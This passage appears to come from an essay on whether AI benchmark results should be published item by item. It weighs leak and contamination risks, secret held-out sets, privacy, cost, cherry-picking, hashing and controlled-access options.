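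Jiang and colleagues reply that openness also helps to prevent leaks, because developers can remove known test items from their training data and outsiders can look for suspicious patterns in the results. But developers have to be willing to remove the items. ISED adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, which a search for exact copies wouldn't find.

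Both recommend keeping some items secret. If a model does much better on the public items than on secret ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned from the public ones. The secret set must be large enough to distinguish such a gap from chance. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 public items and 84% on the secret ones. With 1,000 secret items, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 points, so the 6-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 secret items, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. ISED argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the items to reduce the risk substantially.

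Some items are too dangerous to publish at any time, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. For these, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with a few invented examples. Medical data raise a privacy problem. If a hospital publishes each patient's age, sex and ethnicity next to the model's result, patients in very small subgroups may be identifiable, even without their X-rays.

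Cost is a weaker objection, because the model has already produced its responses and a tester doesn't have to run it again to publish them. At 2,000 characters each, the 10.7 million responses in OpenEval would take about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Logs from agents can be far longer. Checking and converting the files also takes work, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared archive needs lasting funds and staff.

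Publishing full results also makes it easier to cherry-pick. A model that gets 99% of 10,000 items right still makes 100 mistakes, and a critic could make it look useless by quoting only the ten silliest. Someone who compares enough subgroups will also find some with low scores by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. Full results also make selective claims easier to check, since anyone can compare the ten mistakes with the other 9,990 results. Nobody else can do this when a developer publishes only a mean and a few favourable breakdowns.

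### What researchers can do without the questions

Testers can publish more than a mean score without publishing everything. They can replace each question with a code, delay the release, or restrict access to approved researchers. Each option rules out different analyses.

| What outsiders receive | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A code and a score for each item | Compare models item by item, estimate item difficulty, measure consistency over repeated tries | Check labels, reread responses, look for shared content in the failures |
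| The same, plus recorded properties of each item | Also measure accuracy on subgroups with those properties | Find subgroups that nobody recorded |
| Everything, after a delay | Every analysis | Warn users before the release date |
| Everything, for approved researchers only | Every analysis, by those researchers | Let the public check the conclusions |
| Everything, for some of the items | Every analysis of those items | Find failures that occur only in the secret items |

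A hash can serve as the code. The same text always produces the same hash, so two testers can confirm that they used the same question without revealing it. Batzner and colleagues matched items by hash in their reproduction study and found that two runs of one benchmark had no items in common. But changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't match a question with its paraphrase. They also can't hide a short answer, because anyone can calculate the hashes of A, B, C and D and see which one matches.

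Testers could also publish why each response ended and whether it contained an answer, neither of which reveals anything about the question. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, these two facts were enough to separate cut-off responses from wrong answers, but finding right answers that the grading program had marked wrong required the questions and answers.

Jiang and colleagues suggest delaying publication by one testing cycle. This still allows every analysis, but the wait may be too long for people who must decide now whether to use a model. Controlled access is faster. Defense One (2026) describes a NIST programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Such a body could keep the items secret, run other researchers' analyses on the full results and publish only the findings. Jiang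 and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown how well such safeguards work over time.

The questions and answers for many widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, are already public. Developers of the next model would learn almost nothing new about the test from a list of which questions a model got right, so the risk of leaks is no reason to withhold that list.
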